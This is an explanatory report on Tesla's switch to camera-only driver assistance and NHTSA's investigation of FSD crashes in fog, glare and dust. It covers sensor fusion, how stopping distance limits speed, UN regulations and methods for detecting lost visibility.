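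Radar was prone to false alarms. A discarded drink can with its hollow end facing the car may look like a large obstacle, and a sign on a rise in the road may appear to block the lane. Tesla planned to compare successive radar frames and to whitelist the location of a stationary echo once several cars had driven past it safely. Elsewhere, the car would brake mildly at first and use full force only when the calculated probability of a collision reached about 99.99 percent. This was a sensible way to handle bridges and signs, but a car might fail to brake for a vehicle that had broken down at a whitelisted location.

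Less than five years later, Tesla gave up radar. Electrek reported that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have none from May 2021, and that Tesla warned some Autopilot features would be limited at first. The Model S and Model X followed in February 2022, while cars for other markets kept radar longer, according to Motor Authority. Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Electrek reported that Tesla engineers had tried to talk Musk out of the change, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

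Tesla lost some safety endorsements because of the change. NHTSA removed its check marks for automatic emergency braking and three other features on the new cars, Krisher (2021) reported, and Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status. According to InsideEVs, emergency braking and collision warnings did not work on those cars at first, but Tesla expected to restore them within weeks.

Unexpected braking remained a concern after Tesla removed radar. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into the problem in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The outcome favours Tesla on severity, but it doesn't establish whether cars with radar braked unnecessarily more or less often than those without it.

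### "Radar Saves Us"

On the same day, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter asking for everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The request includes emails, meeting notes and chats that discuss the document, and the test records behind it. NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain how the document relates to any design change that affects the alleged defect. The agency wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detection system, and to Tesla's understanding of the "limitations imposed by a vision-only" system in the conditions of the nine crashes.

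The content of "Radar Saves Us" was still not public in early December 2026. Electrek's writer thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detected what cameras missed. That is a reasonable guess, but the document could also be a proposal to use radar to check the cameras, or a memo arguing that radar wouldn't help.

NHTSA's next two requests may be more useful. The agency asks for any validation Tesla did specifically in reduced visibility, before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions or configurations. It also asks what role each kind of sensor played in every version of the system from 2020 to 2026. If Tesla ran the same scenes with and without radar, the results would be the most direct evidence of how the change affected performance.

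Radar could be relevant to FSD's alleged failure to detect a degraded camera view, though NHTSA doesn't have to prove that FSD needs radar. A strong radar echo with no matching object in the camera data suggests that the camera's view may be impaired.

### Ways of combining sensors

Engineers classify fusion methods by the stage at which the sensors' data are combined. Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data. For example, software might project lidar points onto the camera image, which gives some pixels a distance, and pass the result to a single network. This preserves the most information but requires precise alignment and timing. At 30 metres per second, a car moves 1.5 metres in the 50 milliseconds that may separate a camera frame from a lidar sweep.

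In middle fusion, a separate network for each sensor extracts features, such as edges or clusters of points, and places them on a shared map, often a view from above. Another network then finds objects in the map. In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and software merges their lists of objects. An engineer can remove a failed sensor from late fusion quite easily, but the detectors may discard weak evidence before the software merges the lists.

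Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an object occupies a certain patch of road. The camera data are 20 times as likely if the object is present as if it is absent, and so are the radar data. Either sensor alone raises the probability to 17 percent, so a detector with a 50 percent threshold reports nothing. If the sensors' errors are independent, the combined data are 400 times as likely if the object is present, which raises the probability to 80 percent. Late fusion that passes on only finished detections would miss this object, while early or middle fusion could find it.

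A car can use the same arithmetic to answer Musk's question about which sensor to believe. Suppose the radar evidence alone puts the probability that an object is ahead at 80 percent, but the camera's detector reports nothing. On a clear day the camera might miss 5 percent of such objects and give a false alarm on 1 percent of empty patches, so the lack of a detection cuts the probability to 17 percent. In dense fog the camera might miss 90 percent, so the lack of a detection only cuts it to 78 percent. The car should therefore believe the camera on the clear day and the radar in the fog.

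Combining camera and radar data depends on an accurate estimate of how often the camera misses obstacles. A system that still assumes a 5 percent miss rate in fog will calculate only a 17 percent chance that an obstacle is present and drive on, even though the radar detected it. A wrong estimate is a harder problem than disagreement between the sensors, because disagreement at least shows up in the data.

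Software that combines distance measurements from several sensors usually weights each one by one over the square of its typical error. If a camera puts a car at 60 metres with an error of 6 metres, and a lidar puts it at 50 metres with an error of 2, the lidar gets nine times the weight and the combined estimate is 51 metres. This only works for ordinary noise. If the lidar has measured a patch of fog 5 metres away instead of the car, the software has to reject that measurement, because any average of 5 and 60 metres is meaningless.

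### When sensors miss together

If two sensors each miss an object 10 percent of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it 1 percent of the time, but weather can easily make their misses correlated.

A hypothetical car spends a tenth of its time in storms. Its camera and lidar each miss 1 percent of objects in clear weather and 91 percent in storms, or 10 percent on average. Its radar misses 10 percent in any weather because of its coarse resolution. The table assumes that detection by one sensor is enough and that misses are independent within each kind of weather.

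| Sensors | All miss in clear weather | All miss in a storm | All miss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 0.01% | 83% | 8.3% |
| Camera and radar | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0.001% | 8.3% | 0.83% |

The camera and lidar miss objects together more than eight times as often as the simple calculation suggests, and nearly all of those misses happen in storms. Replacing the lidar with radar brings the overall rate of joint misses back to 1 percent, even though radar is the worst of the three sensors in clear weather. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits how fog affects real sensors. In low sun, lidar would complement the camera much better.

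Adding a second sensor can make a car safer or less safe, depending on how the software uses it. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an object, it fails to brake whenever either one misses. If each sensor independently misses 10 percent of the time, the car fails to brake 19 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as with one sensor. The same rule makes false alarms much rarer. If each sensor independently reports an object that isn't there 1 percent of the time, both do so together only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for a car that acts on either sensor.

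### Fusion experiments in bad weather

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), by Bijelic and colleagues, showed one way to adjust the weights automatically. The researchers collected data over 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe and trained their network on clear weather only. The network weighted each region of each sensor's data based on its entropy, a measure of how much varied detail it contains. A part of the image that fog has turned uniformly grey has low entropy, so it counts for less. The measure is imperfect because random noise also raises entropy.

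*SAMFusion* (2024), by Palladin and colleagues, combines data from cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera, weighting each sensor according to distance and visibility. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are among the hardest objects to detect at long range in fog. In those conditions, SAMFusion's average precision for detecting them was 17.2 points higher than that of the next best method.

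Huang and colleagues, in *L4DR* (2025), combined lidar with imaging radar and improved detection by up to 20 percent over lidar alone in simulated fog. They added the fog only to the lidar data, so the test favors radar by assuming that fog doesn't affect it.

K-Radar, a dataset that Paek and colleagues released in 2022, has about 35,000 frames of imaging radar with matching lidar and camera data, recorded in real conditions that include fog, rain and heavy snow. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion* (2025), Paek and Kong used K-Radar to test a middle-fusion method designed to keep working when a sensor degrades or fails. The method scored 73.6 out of 100 for locating cars in three dimensions, 20.1 points more than the best earlier method.

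These results make it hard to argue that conflicting sensors must do more harm than good. The fusion method also matters a lot, since a 20-point gain on the same dataset is larger than many differences between sensors. None of the experiments compares a fused system with Tesla's cameras and software, and an average score doesn't measure how far ahead a car could detect a stopped vehicle.

### The 2016 Florida crash

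On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car had both a camera and radar. Tesla said soon afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in Jalopnik's *The First Fatal Crash In A Self-Driving Car Has Happened*).

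The official findings give little support to that explanation, which made the crash famous as a case of poor visibility. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness saw no problem with glare. NHTSA calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 119 km/h, the car covered about 230 metres in that time, and an attentive driver could have stopped in about 130 metres.

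White paint against a bright sky may still have reduced the contrast in the camera image. Nobody can check this, because the images investigators recovered from the car did not show the crash.

The investigators instead attributed the failure to the system's design. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that the radar and the camera had to agree before the car would brake automatically. The camera software was trained mainly on images of the rear of vehicles, so it did not treat the side of a trailer as a valid target. The radar was set up for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and the truck was crossing the car's path. NHTSA adds that designers choose such rules to avoid braking unnecessarily. NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck, and concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to do so.

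Morris (2016), in *Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot ‘Blind Spot’*, offered an early theory that a radar in the car's nose might not cover the underside of a high trailer. Both agencies explained the crash without this theory. None of the dozen or so manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic, regardless of where they mounted their sensors.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods. He had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active.

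Tesla's plan to let radar trigger braking on its own followed four months later, but it did not end such crashes. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla using partial automation hit a semitrailer. Tesla was still fitting radar to its cars at the time.

### Would radar have prevented the FSD crashes?

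Jalopnik argues that radar would have detected the obstacles that FSD missed. Radar would very likely have received an echo from them, since glare, fog and dust barely affect it. But an echo doesn't guarantee that the system will detect an obstacle, as the Florida crash shows.

Radar would probably have helped most in the crashes where FSD lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it, if that vehicle was moving. Even older radars track moving traffic well. NHTSA has not published how many of those lead vehicles were moving.

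The Rimrock crash is weaker evidence for radar. The Tesla hit a stopped SUV and a pedestrian, Johna Story, and older radar systems often discarded echoes from stationary objects. Most of the crashes into parked emergency vehicles that prompted NHTSA's Autopilot investigation happened before Tesla dropped radar. The 2021 Model Y at Rimrock may even have left the factory with a radar unit, depending on the month it was built. If it did, switching the unit back on with the old software might not have saved Story, though a modern imaging radar would have had a better chance.

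So the claim is plausible for some of the nine crashes but has not been proven for any of them. To test it, an engineer would need to know the speed and position of each obstacle and run a specific radar and fusion program on a reconstruction of the scene. The result would depend heavily on whether the software brakes for a radar echo that the cameras do not confirm.

Slowing down could have prevented some of the same crashes without any new sensor. A camera-only car can avoid a stationary SUV in glare or fog if it always keeps its stopping distance within the range of its cameras, though it may have to drive very slowly where a car with good radar could safely go faster.

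## Setting a speed the sensors can support

A car can brake for a stationary obstacle in its lane and avoid hitting it only if it can stop within the distance at which it detects the obstacle. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, and the delay t is the time in seconds from when the obstacle comes into detection range to when the brakes act. This delay includes the time needed for perception (often over several frames), planning and the build-up of brake pressure. The car travels v·t metres without slowing during the delay, then v²/(2a) metres while braking, where a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The total stopping distance, d, must not exceed the detection range.

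Of these quantities, the planner can choose only speed. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018), which uses the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, points out that the detection range at any moment may be close to the figure on the sensor's data sheet or far below it. The available deceleration also varies, depending on the tyres, brakes, load and road grip. If the car is already going too fast to stop within its detection range when an obstacle appears, braking can only make the collision less severe.

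### From range to speed

Suppose the delay is 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. At 65 mph (105 km/h, or 29 metres per second), the car travels 14.5 metres before the brakes act and 70.4 metres while braking, for a total of about 85 metres.

Solving the formula for speed gives the highest speed that a detection range R can support:

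v = a·(√(t² + 2R/a) − t)

The table applies this to three ranges. The shortest, 31 metres, is the lidar range calculated earlier for fog with 50-metre visibility. The wet-road column assumes braking at 4 metres per second squared. The last column assumes that a driver has to take over and needs 2.5 seconds to start braking.

| Detection range | System brakes, dry road | System brakes, wet road | Driver brakes, dry road |
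|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 71 mph (114 km/h) | 59 mph (95 km/h) | 51 mph (82 km/h) |
| 50 m | 48 mph (78 km/h) | 40 mph (65 km/h) | 31 mph (49 km/h) |
| 31 m | 37 mph (59 km/h) | 31 mph (50 km/h) | 21 mph (34 km/h) |

A car that exceeds these speeds may be unable to stop in time. At 65 mph with a 50-metre detection range, a car that brakes as soon as possible still hits the obstacle at about 46 mph. At 55 mph it would hit at about 28 mph, so driving 10 mph slower reduces the impact speed by 18 mph.

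The range in the formula has to be the detection range, not the meteorological visibility. Using a 40-metre visibility reading as the range gives a maximum speed of 43 mph on a dry road, but the lidars that Bijelic and colleagues tested reached 25 metres at best, which supports only 33 mph.

### When a driver has to brake

If the system relies on its driver to brake, the driver's reaction time replaces most of the 0.5-second delay. With a 2.5-second delay, the car covers 73 metres at 65 mph before it begins to slow, and its stopping distance grows from 85 to about 143 metres.

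*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) explains that AASHTO, the American association of state highway officials, assumes a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, which gives a design stopping distance of 85 metres at 60 km/h. At 65 mph, the same assumptions give 197 metres. These distances assume that the person is already driving. Someone who has been supervising software may well need longer to react, and research on takeover time supports this.

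A warning one second before impact leaves no time to brake, as the earlier crash example showed, and even a few seconds may not be enough. At 65 mph, a warning three seconds ahead leaves half a second of braking at best, and the car hits at 58 mph. With four seconds' warning, it hits at 40 mph. To stop in time, the driver needs the warning about 4.9 seconds ahead, when the obstacle is 143 metres away.

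In fog, the loss of visibility has to trigger that warning before the system detects an obstacle, because a car travelling at 65 mph with a detection range of 50 metres reaches the obstacle 1.7 seconds after first detecting it.

The car can slow down while the driver reacts. If it starts to slow at 3 metres per second squared as soon as it gives the warning, and the driver brakes harder 2.5 seconds later, the total stopping distance falls from 143 to about 102 metres. This is a larger reduction than most plausible improvements in the driver's reaction time would give.

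### What the stopping rule leaves out

The formula assumes a stationary obstacle. On a two-lane road, an oncoming car may be overtaking in the automated car's lane, and both must then stop within the distance between them. If the two cars brake equally well, each can use only half the range. A 50-metre range then supports 33 mph instead of 48, if the other driver is equally careful.

Slowing down may not make it safe to turn across traffic. A car that needs six seconds to cross a road must be able to detect any vehicle that could reach it in that time. Traffic at 50 mph covers 134 metres in six seconds, so a car with a 50-metre sensor range can't do this even when stopped at the junction. It has to wait or take a route without that turn.

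People can also come into view well inside the detection range. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) examines how an automated car should choose its speed when someone might step out from behind a parked vehicle. A parked motorhome, for example, blocks the view of both sensors and human drivers. Whether the car must slow down depends largely on how much room it leaves beside the parked vehicle. If a person appears one second before the car would reach them, a car with the 0.5-second delay and dry-road braking can stop in time only at 13 mph or less, even if its sensors can see 100 metres down the street.

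Detection range varies with the object, and sensors detect small or dark objects later than large, bright ones. In the 50-metre fog, a tenfold increase in returned power raised the calculated lidar range from 31 to 44 metres. If the software set the car's speed by the distance at which it usually detects pale vans, it would allow 45 mph, and the car would hit a dark obstacle at about 28 mph. The speed should therefore depend on the hardest-to-detect object that the car must not hit, perhaps a person in dark clothes or a tyre lying in the lane. The formula can't determine which objects the car must not hit, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

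The car also has to estimate its sensing range from imperfect data. If the estimate is 50 metres and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the true range is shorter than 50 metres half the time and shorter than 30 metres about 2 percent of the time. To be safe in all but those 2 percent of cases, the car has to drive at 36 mph rather than the 48 mph that a 50-metre range would allow. A more precise estimate would let it drive faster with the same sensors.

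Fog banks and dust clouds make sensor range harder to estimate because it can change within a second or two. A car travelling at 71 mph, a speed that a 100-metre range supports, needs about 77 metres to slow to 37 mph, the speed that a 31-metre range supports. It can slow down before entering the fog only if its software treats the road hidden in the fog as possibly blocked. If the software assumes the road is clear because it has detected no object, the car will keep its speed until it is inside the fog.

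Finally, a slow car may be hit from behind. If an automated car does 37 mph while other traffic does 65, a car behind closes on it at 28 mph. With a 2.5-second reaction and dry-road braking, the driver behind needs to notice the slow car from about 44 metres away to avoid it. A lorry driver braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 51 metres, so in fog the car driver might avoid a collision that the lorry driver could not. This is some reason to avoid slowing abruptly and to use hazard lights or a rear fog lamp. It is a weaker reason not to slow at all, because the car driver would need 143 metres to stop behind a car that had already crashed. A car that stops in a traffic lane poses the same problem to everyone behind it.

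### Rules that tie speed to detection range

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the clearest legal version of the stopping rule. It covers Level 3 automated lane keeping systems on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, which made them mainly traffic jam assistants, according to *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h.

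A manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can reliably recognise a target, allowing for wear over the vehicle's life. The United Nations table sets the minimum declared range at 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. It assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared. Under the stopping formula, these figures imply a delay of roughly half a second at 70 km/h and above, and just over a second at 60 km/h, so the regulators seem to have done much the same calculation, with a little more margin at low speed.

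Those are top speeds for good conditions. The regulation also defines a "maximum operational speed", which the system sets according to the current environment and the state of its sensors. Up to that speed, it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. A car can't always achieve the listed range or braking, for instance on a slippery road, so the regulation requires the system to adapt its speed to what it can detect and how hard it can brake. If the relation in the table also held in fog, a 50-metre range would allow 70 km/h, or 43 mph.

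The regulation gives no speeds for particular kinds of weather. Manufacturers must describe how their system detects and compensates for a reduced range, and assessors judge the description. Slowing down is one of the listed examples, but a system may also block activation or hand control back to the driver, so a car can comply without driving slowly through fog.

The regulation leaves open some of the same cases as the stopping formula. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view. Above that, it only needs strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. The minimum gap to the car in front at 60 km/h is 26.7 metres, but a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop from that speed. The gap is therefore enough only if the car in front also travels some distance while stopping, and a car that runs into a stationary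 lorry in fog travels almost none.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets looser rules for driver assistance systems such as FSD. It defines detection range in nearly the same words, but it takes the system's current maximum speed from the driver's setting or the road's speed limit, neither of which changes when fog forms. The system's control strategy must allow for the driver's reaction time, and when the system recognises that it is approaching one of its limits, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". At Level 2, the driver is therefore the main safeguard against driving too fast for the sensors' range. The United States applies neither regulation, so neither governs the cars in NHTSA's investigation.

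### What Tesla has said about FSD's speed

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access users in November 2026. Tesla says the software should choose more appropriate speeds in school zones and bad weather, according to Nedelea's InsideEVs article *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. A Chinese text of Tesla's announcement, in 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026), calls the speed control in those situations "more natural".

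Neither account gives a speed, a visibility or a detection range, so it isn't clear whether version 15 slows down more in fog than its predecessor did, or whether it drives slowly enough to stop within the range of its cameras. "Natural" is also a doubtful standard, because people often drive too fast in fog to stop within the distance they can see. Software that matched them would feel natural to its passengers but have the same problem.

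Tesla also advertises a 25-fold improvement in critical safety situations, but Nedelea notes that the company doesn't give the starting figure or the conditions. One early user found the new version more cautious around pedestrians on a drive of about 25 minutes, but this doesn't show how it performs in fog or glare.

Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reports that an earlier update brought a 20 percent faster reaction time and a better understanding of the scene in low visibility. If the formula's whole 0.5-second delay shrank to 0.4 seconds, a car at 65 mph would stop about 3 metres sooner, and the speed that a 50-metre range supports would rise by roughly 1 mph. Extending the range from 50 to 60 metres would add about 5 mph. The better understanding in low visibility could therefore matter more than the faster reaction, but Tesla North gives no distance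 for it.

If Tesla supplies the detection distances that NHTSA has requested, investigators can compare them with the speeds in the crash records to determine whether the car in each of the nine crashes was going faster than its cameras could support.

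## Detecting lost visibility and warning the driver in time

A car's software has to detect that its sensing range has shrunk before the car can slow down to suit the shorter range or prompt the driver to take over. A missed object "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues put it, so the software has to rely on indirect signs of degradation, each of which fails in some conditions.

### Signs in the camera image

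Fog multiplies the difference in brightness between a lane marking and the asphalt beside it by e^(−βd), where β is the extinction coefficient and d is the distance. Suppose the difference is 1,000 units at 20 metres and 300 units at 40 metres. Then β is ln(1,000/300)/20, or 0.06 per metre, and the visibility is about 50 metres. This calculation assumes the same paint and lighting at both distances, so worn markings or a shadow will distort the estimate. The method also doesn't detect stray sunlight in the lens, which lowers contrast without changing the difference in brightness.

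A trained classifier can detect other problems, such as mud and water drops. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained networks to label each pixel of a car camera's image as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. In their main comparison, the best network labelled 94 percent of pixels correctly. They also found serious faults in the dataset, which is public and used by others. Most scenes appear in seven or eight consecutive frames, and the standard split put frames of the same scene in both the training and the test set, so a network could score well by remembering the scene. They made a new split to prevent this. They also found 685 images with an obvious labelling error and about 1,375 with inconsistent labels. They did not correct the test labels, so the 94 percent figure partly measures agreement with wrong labels.

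Pixel accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. A drop that covers 1 percent of the image can hide a pedestrian, and a classifier that ignored the drop would still label the other 99 percent correctly. A classifier for dirt on the lens is not designed to find fog. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators failed to isolate fog.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) shows how much a detector's scope matters. It describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that looks for two faults, a covered lens that wipes out texture and an abrupt change in the brightness of the scene. On one public dataset, the monitor caught about 67 percent of the faults within its stated scope and 1.6 percent of those outside it. It gave no false alarms in about nine camera-hours, but the test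 was so short that the true rate could still be one every three hours. Detecting these faults from a car is harder because the camera's view changes all the time.

How quickly visibility drops also affects how easily a system can detect the loss. *Hidden Hazards* (2026), which tests driving models on degraded images, gives the models four frames at a time. It degrades only the latest frame to represent a sudden condition and all four to represent a lasting one. A detector that compares each frame with the previous ones should catch the burst of light at a tunnel exit, but it may miss fog that thickens over several minutes, because the earlier frames are nearly as grey.

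### Lidar points and disagreement between sensors

Fog and smoke leave traces in lidar data, including stray points close to the sensor and missing points further out. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, used such traces to detect lidar degradation on a ground robot in smoke-filled tunnels. Their software computes 12 measures for each scan, including the number of points, how densely they cluster, how bright they are, and how far the lidar estimate of the robot's position differs from the radar estimate. They trained a neural network to reproduce sequences of these measures, using only runs in clean air. The software flags the lidar as degraded when the network's error on a new sequence exceeds the 99th percentile of its errors in clean air.

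In smoke, the robot switched to radar both when the lidar data gradually deteriorated and when scans stopped arriving. In clean air, it did not switch unnecessarily. These results are encouraging, but they come from four runs without an independent record of the robot's position.

The method would also be slow for a car. The lidar delivered about five scans a second. Each judgement covered 100 scans, or about 20 seconds, and the software averaged the latest 50 judgements, made over about 10 seconds. The alarm can come before all the scans show smoke, and a separate rule reacts when the newest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. Still, a car at 65 mph covers 290 metres in 10 seconds. With shorter spans, the method would react faster but give more false alarms.

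Point counts depend on the scene as well as the air. An empty road returns few points even on a clear day, and Smith and colleagues recorded more points on a target during fog than after it. Echoes from what should be empty air just in front of the sensor are a better sign of fog, and Lee bases range estimates on them.

Comparing sensors works best when a condition affects only one of them. If lidar detects a car ahead and the camera does not, low sun may have blinded the camera, but the disagreement alone doesn't establish which sensor is wrong. In dense fog both may miss the car, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. FSD could only compare its cameras with each other where their views overlap. That might reveal a dirty lens or glare in one of them, but fog affects them all alike.

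### Uncertain and unfamiliar inputs

Software can also monitor its own confidence. If detections flicker or their scores fall, the view may have worsened. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a case that combined severe sun glare with a stop sign altered to confuse the software. The perception system gave no reliable or consistent output within the distance the car needed. Because the sign was also altered, the case doesn't isolate the effect of glare. A more basic limit of confidence monitoring is that a stalled car completely hidden by fog may produce no candidate detection, and therefore no score to monitor.

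Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, tests whether the input resembles the training data. It can catch conditions that nobody listed in advance, but it may also flag harmless ones, such as a lorry with strange paintwork on a clear day. A more serious error is possible if the training data include foggy images, because the test may then miss fog too thick for any camera. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such tests as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensor data, the context, the data flow and the model's outputs.

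Two related papers, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), track errors in the software's predictions of where other road users will go, and try to detect when those errors start to follow a different pattern. Both evaluate detectors by their worst-case average delay and the mean time between false alarms. Shortening the delay generally makes false alarms more frequent.

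The best possible detector takes roughly ln(T)/D frames to detect lost visibility, where T is the mean number of frames between false alarms and D measures how much evidence each degraded frame provides. At 10 frames a second and a D of 0.5, allowing one false alarm an hour (T = 36,000) gives a delay of about 2.1 seconds. Allowing only one every 100 hours raises the delay to 3.0 seconds, so a car at 65 mph travels about 26 metres further before detection. Thin fog provides less evidence per frame, and halving D doubles both delays.

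A system can compute prediction errors only for road users it is tracking, so these errors cannot reveal a vehicle that the cameras never detected.

### Weather data and the sun's position

Weather services can warn of fog before the car reaches it, but fog banks and dust clouds are often too local for weather stations to detect. Weather stations also don't measure dirt on the windscreen.

Sun glare is easier to anticipate. The time and the car's location and heading determine where the sun will be in the camera's view, so software could have predicted the low sun at Rimrock without an image. The calculation leaves out clouds, hills and the state of the glass, so it can show that glare is possible but not how bad it is. Outside data work best when they lower the threshold at which the system accepts other signs of lost visibility.

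### Choosing the threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the system acts. Suppose visibility is degraded in 1 percent of driving minutes. In 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, 100 are degraded and 9,900 are clear. A detector that catches 95 percent of the degraded minutes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clear ones gives 95 correct alerts and 99 wrong ones. The table compares this threshold with a lower and a higher one for the same kind of detector. All the figures are invented.

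| Threshold | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | Clear minutes wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 495 | 83% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 99 | 51% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 10 | 11% |

About half of the middle setting's alerts are false, even though both its error rates look small, because clear minutes are much more common than degraded ones. Someone who drives an hour a day would get about four false alerts a week and might well learn to ignore every alert, including the correct ones. The high threshold gives far more reliable alerts but misses four times as many degraded minutes.

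Outside data can reduce the share of false alerts without a better detector. If a fog forecast and the time of day raise the expected share of degraded minutes from 1 to 20 percent, only 4 percent of the middle setting's alerts are false. The system could use a low threshold on mornings with a fog forecast and a high one on clear afternoons.

The rule Taylor and colleagues propose for deciding which object detections to keep works equally well for alerts. The designer chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If the view is degraded with probability p, the expected loss is λp for staying silent and 1 − p for alerting, so the system should alert when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). A designer who accepts 20 false alarms to avoid one miss would set the threshold at about 5 percent.

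The right threshold λ depends on what the system does next. A false message on the screen does little harm, a false chime is irritating, and sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash. A sensible design could use a low threshold for showing a message or slowing slightly, and a higher one for braking firmly or handing control back to the driver.

### Tesla's system since 2021

According to NHTSA, Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, and delivered it to new and existing cars in a software update. Tesla started work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal Rimrock crash. NHTSA mentions updates "made in response to known subject crashes", so the two events are probably connected. If the crash report did prompt the work, the seven months Tesla took to file it may also have delayed the improvement.

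Tesla estimated that the update might have affected 3 of the 9 crashes if the cars had been running it. In the other six, the updated software might still have missed the degradation or detected it too late, or the car might have crashed for another reason. Tesla's analysis is not public, so outsiders can't tell which. NHTSA is concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026 the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

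In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists two components as updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many training, validation and test examples Tesla used for each, how many of these showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and where Tesla set the threshold. It also asks for the counts of correct and incorrect results and ten random examples of every condition that triggers each component. Both components are probably trained classifiers, because these questions fit that kind of system. The word "legacy" suggests that the first is older.

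NHTSA does not explain in its letter what the Ranker ranks, whether it replaced the older component or runs beside it, or whether either one can slow the car as well as trigger an alert. The Ranker may be the update that Tesla began in June 2024, but no public source confirms this. NHTSA asks whether each crashed car had the Ranker installed, which implies that some may have.

The agency also asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds because of photon counting, its method of feeding the network less processed camera data. If the network works from the raw readings, a washed-out picture may no longer mean that it has lost visibility. Tesla would then have reason to raise the thresholds, but if it overestimated the benefit, the system would fail to warn the driver when it should.

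NHTSA also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term Tesla often uses in internal documents when it measures performance, and to say whether the definition has changed over time. If it has, a falling number of regressions would not necessarily mean that the software had improved.

Tesla's answers about the two components were not public by early December 2026 and may never be. In December 2024, Tesla requested confidential treatment "in perpetuity" for everything it had marked in its first set of answers, arguing that competitors could use the material to improve their own technology.

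### False slowdowns

NHTSA also asks about every FSD update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the false braking or slowing they cause. It asks how Tesla achieved each reduction, for instance by moving a threshold or adding training data, and what trade-offs Tesla observed. Raising the threshold would have made the car smoother on clear days but more likely to miss real fog or glare. The question doesn't establish that Tesla raised it, but the answer would show whether it had.

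Tesla had good reason to want fewer slowdowns. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing summary of its investigation into "phantom braking", counts reports from about 25,900 vehicles. Drivers typically described the car slowing by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Some of Tesla's complaint and field data were consistent with the timing of its switch to cameras alone. NHTSA found no collisions. After Tesla changed the software in early 2022, reports fell substantially, to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

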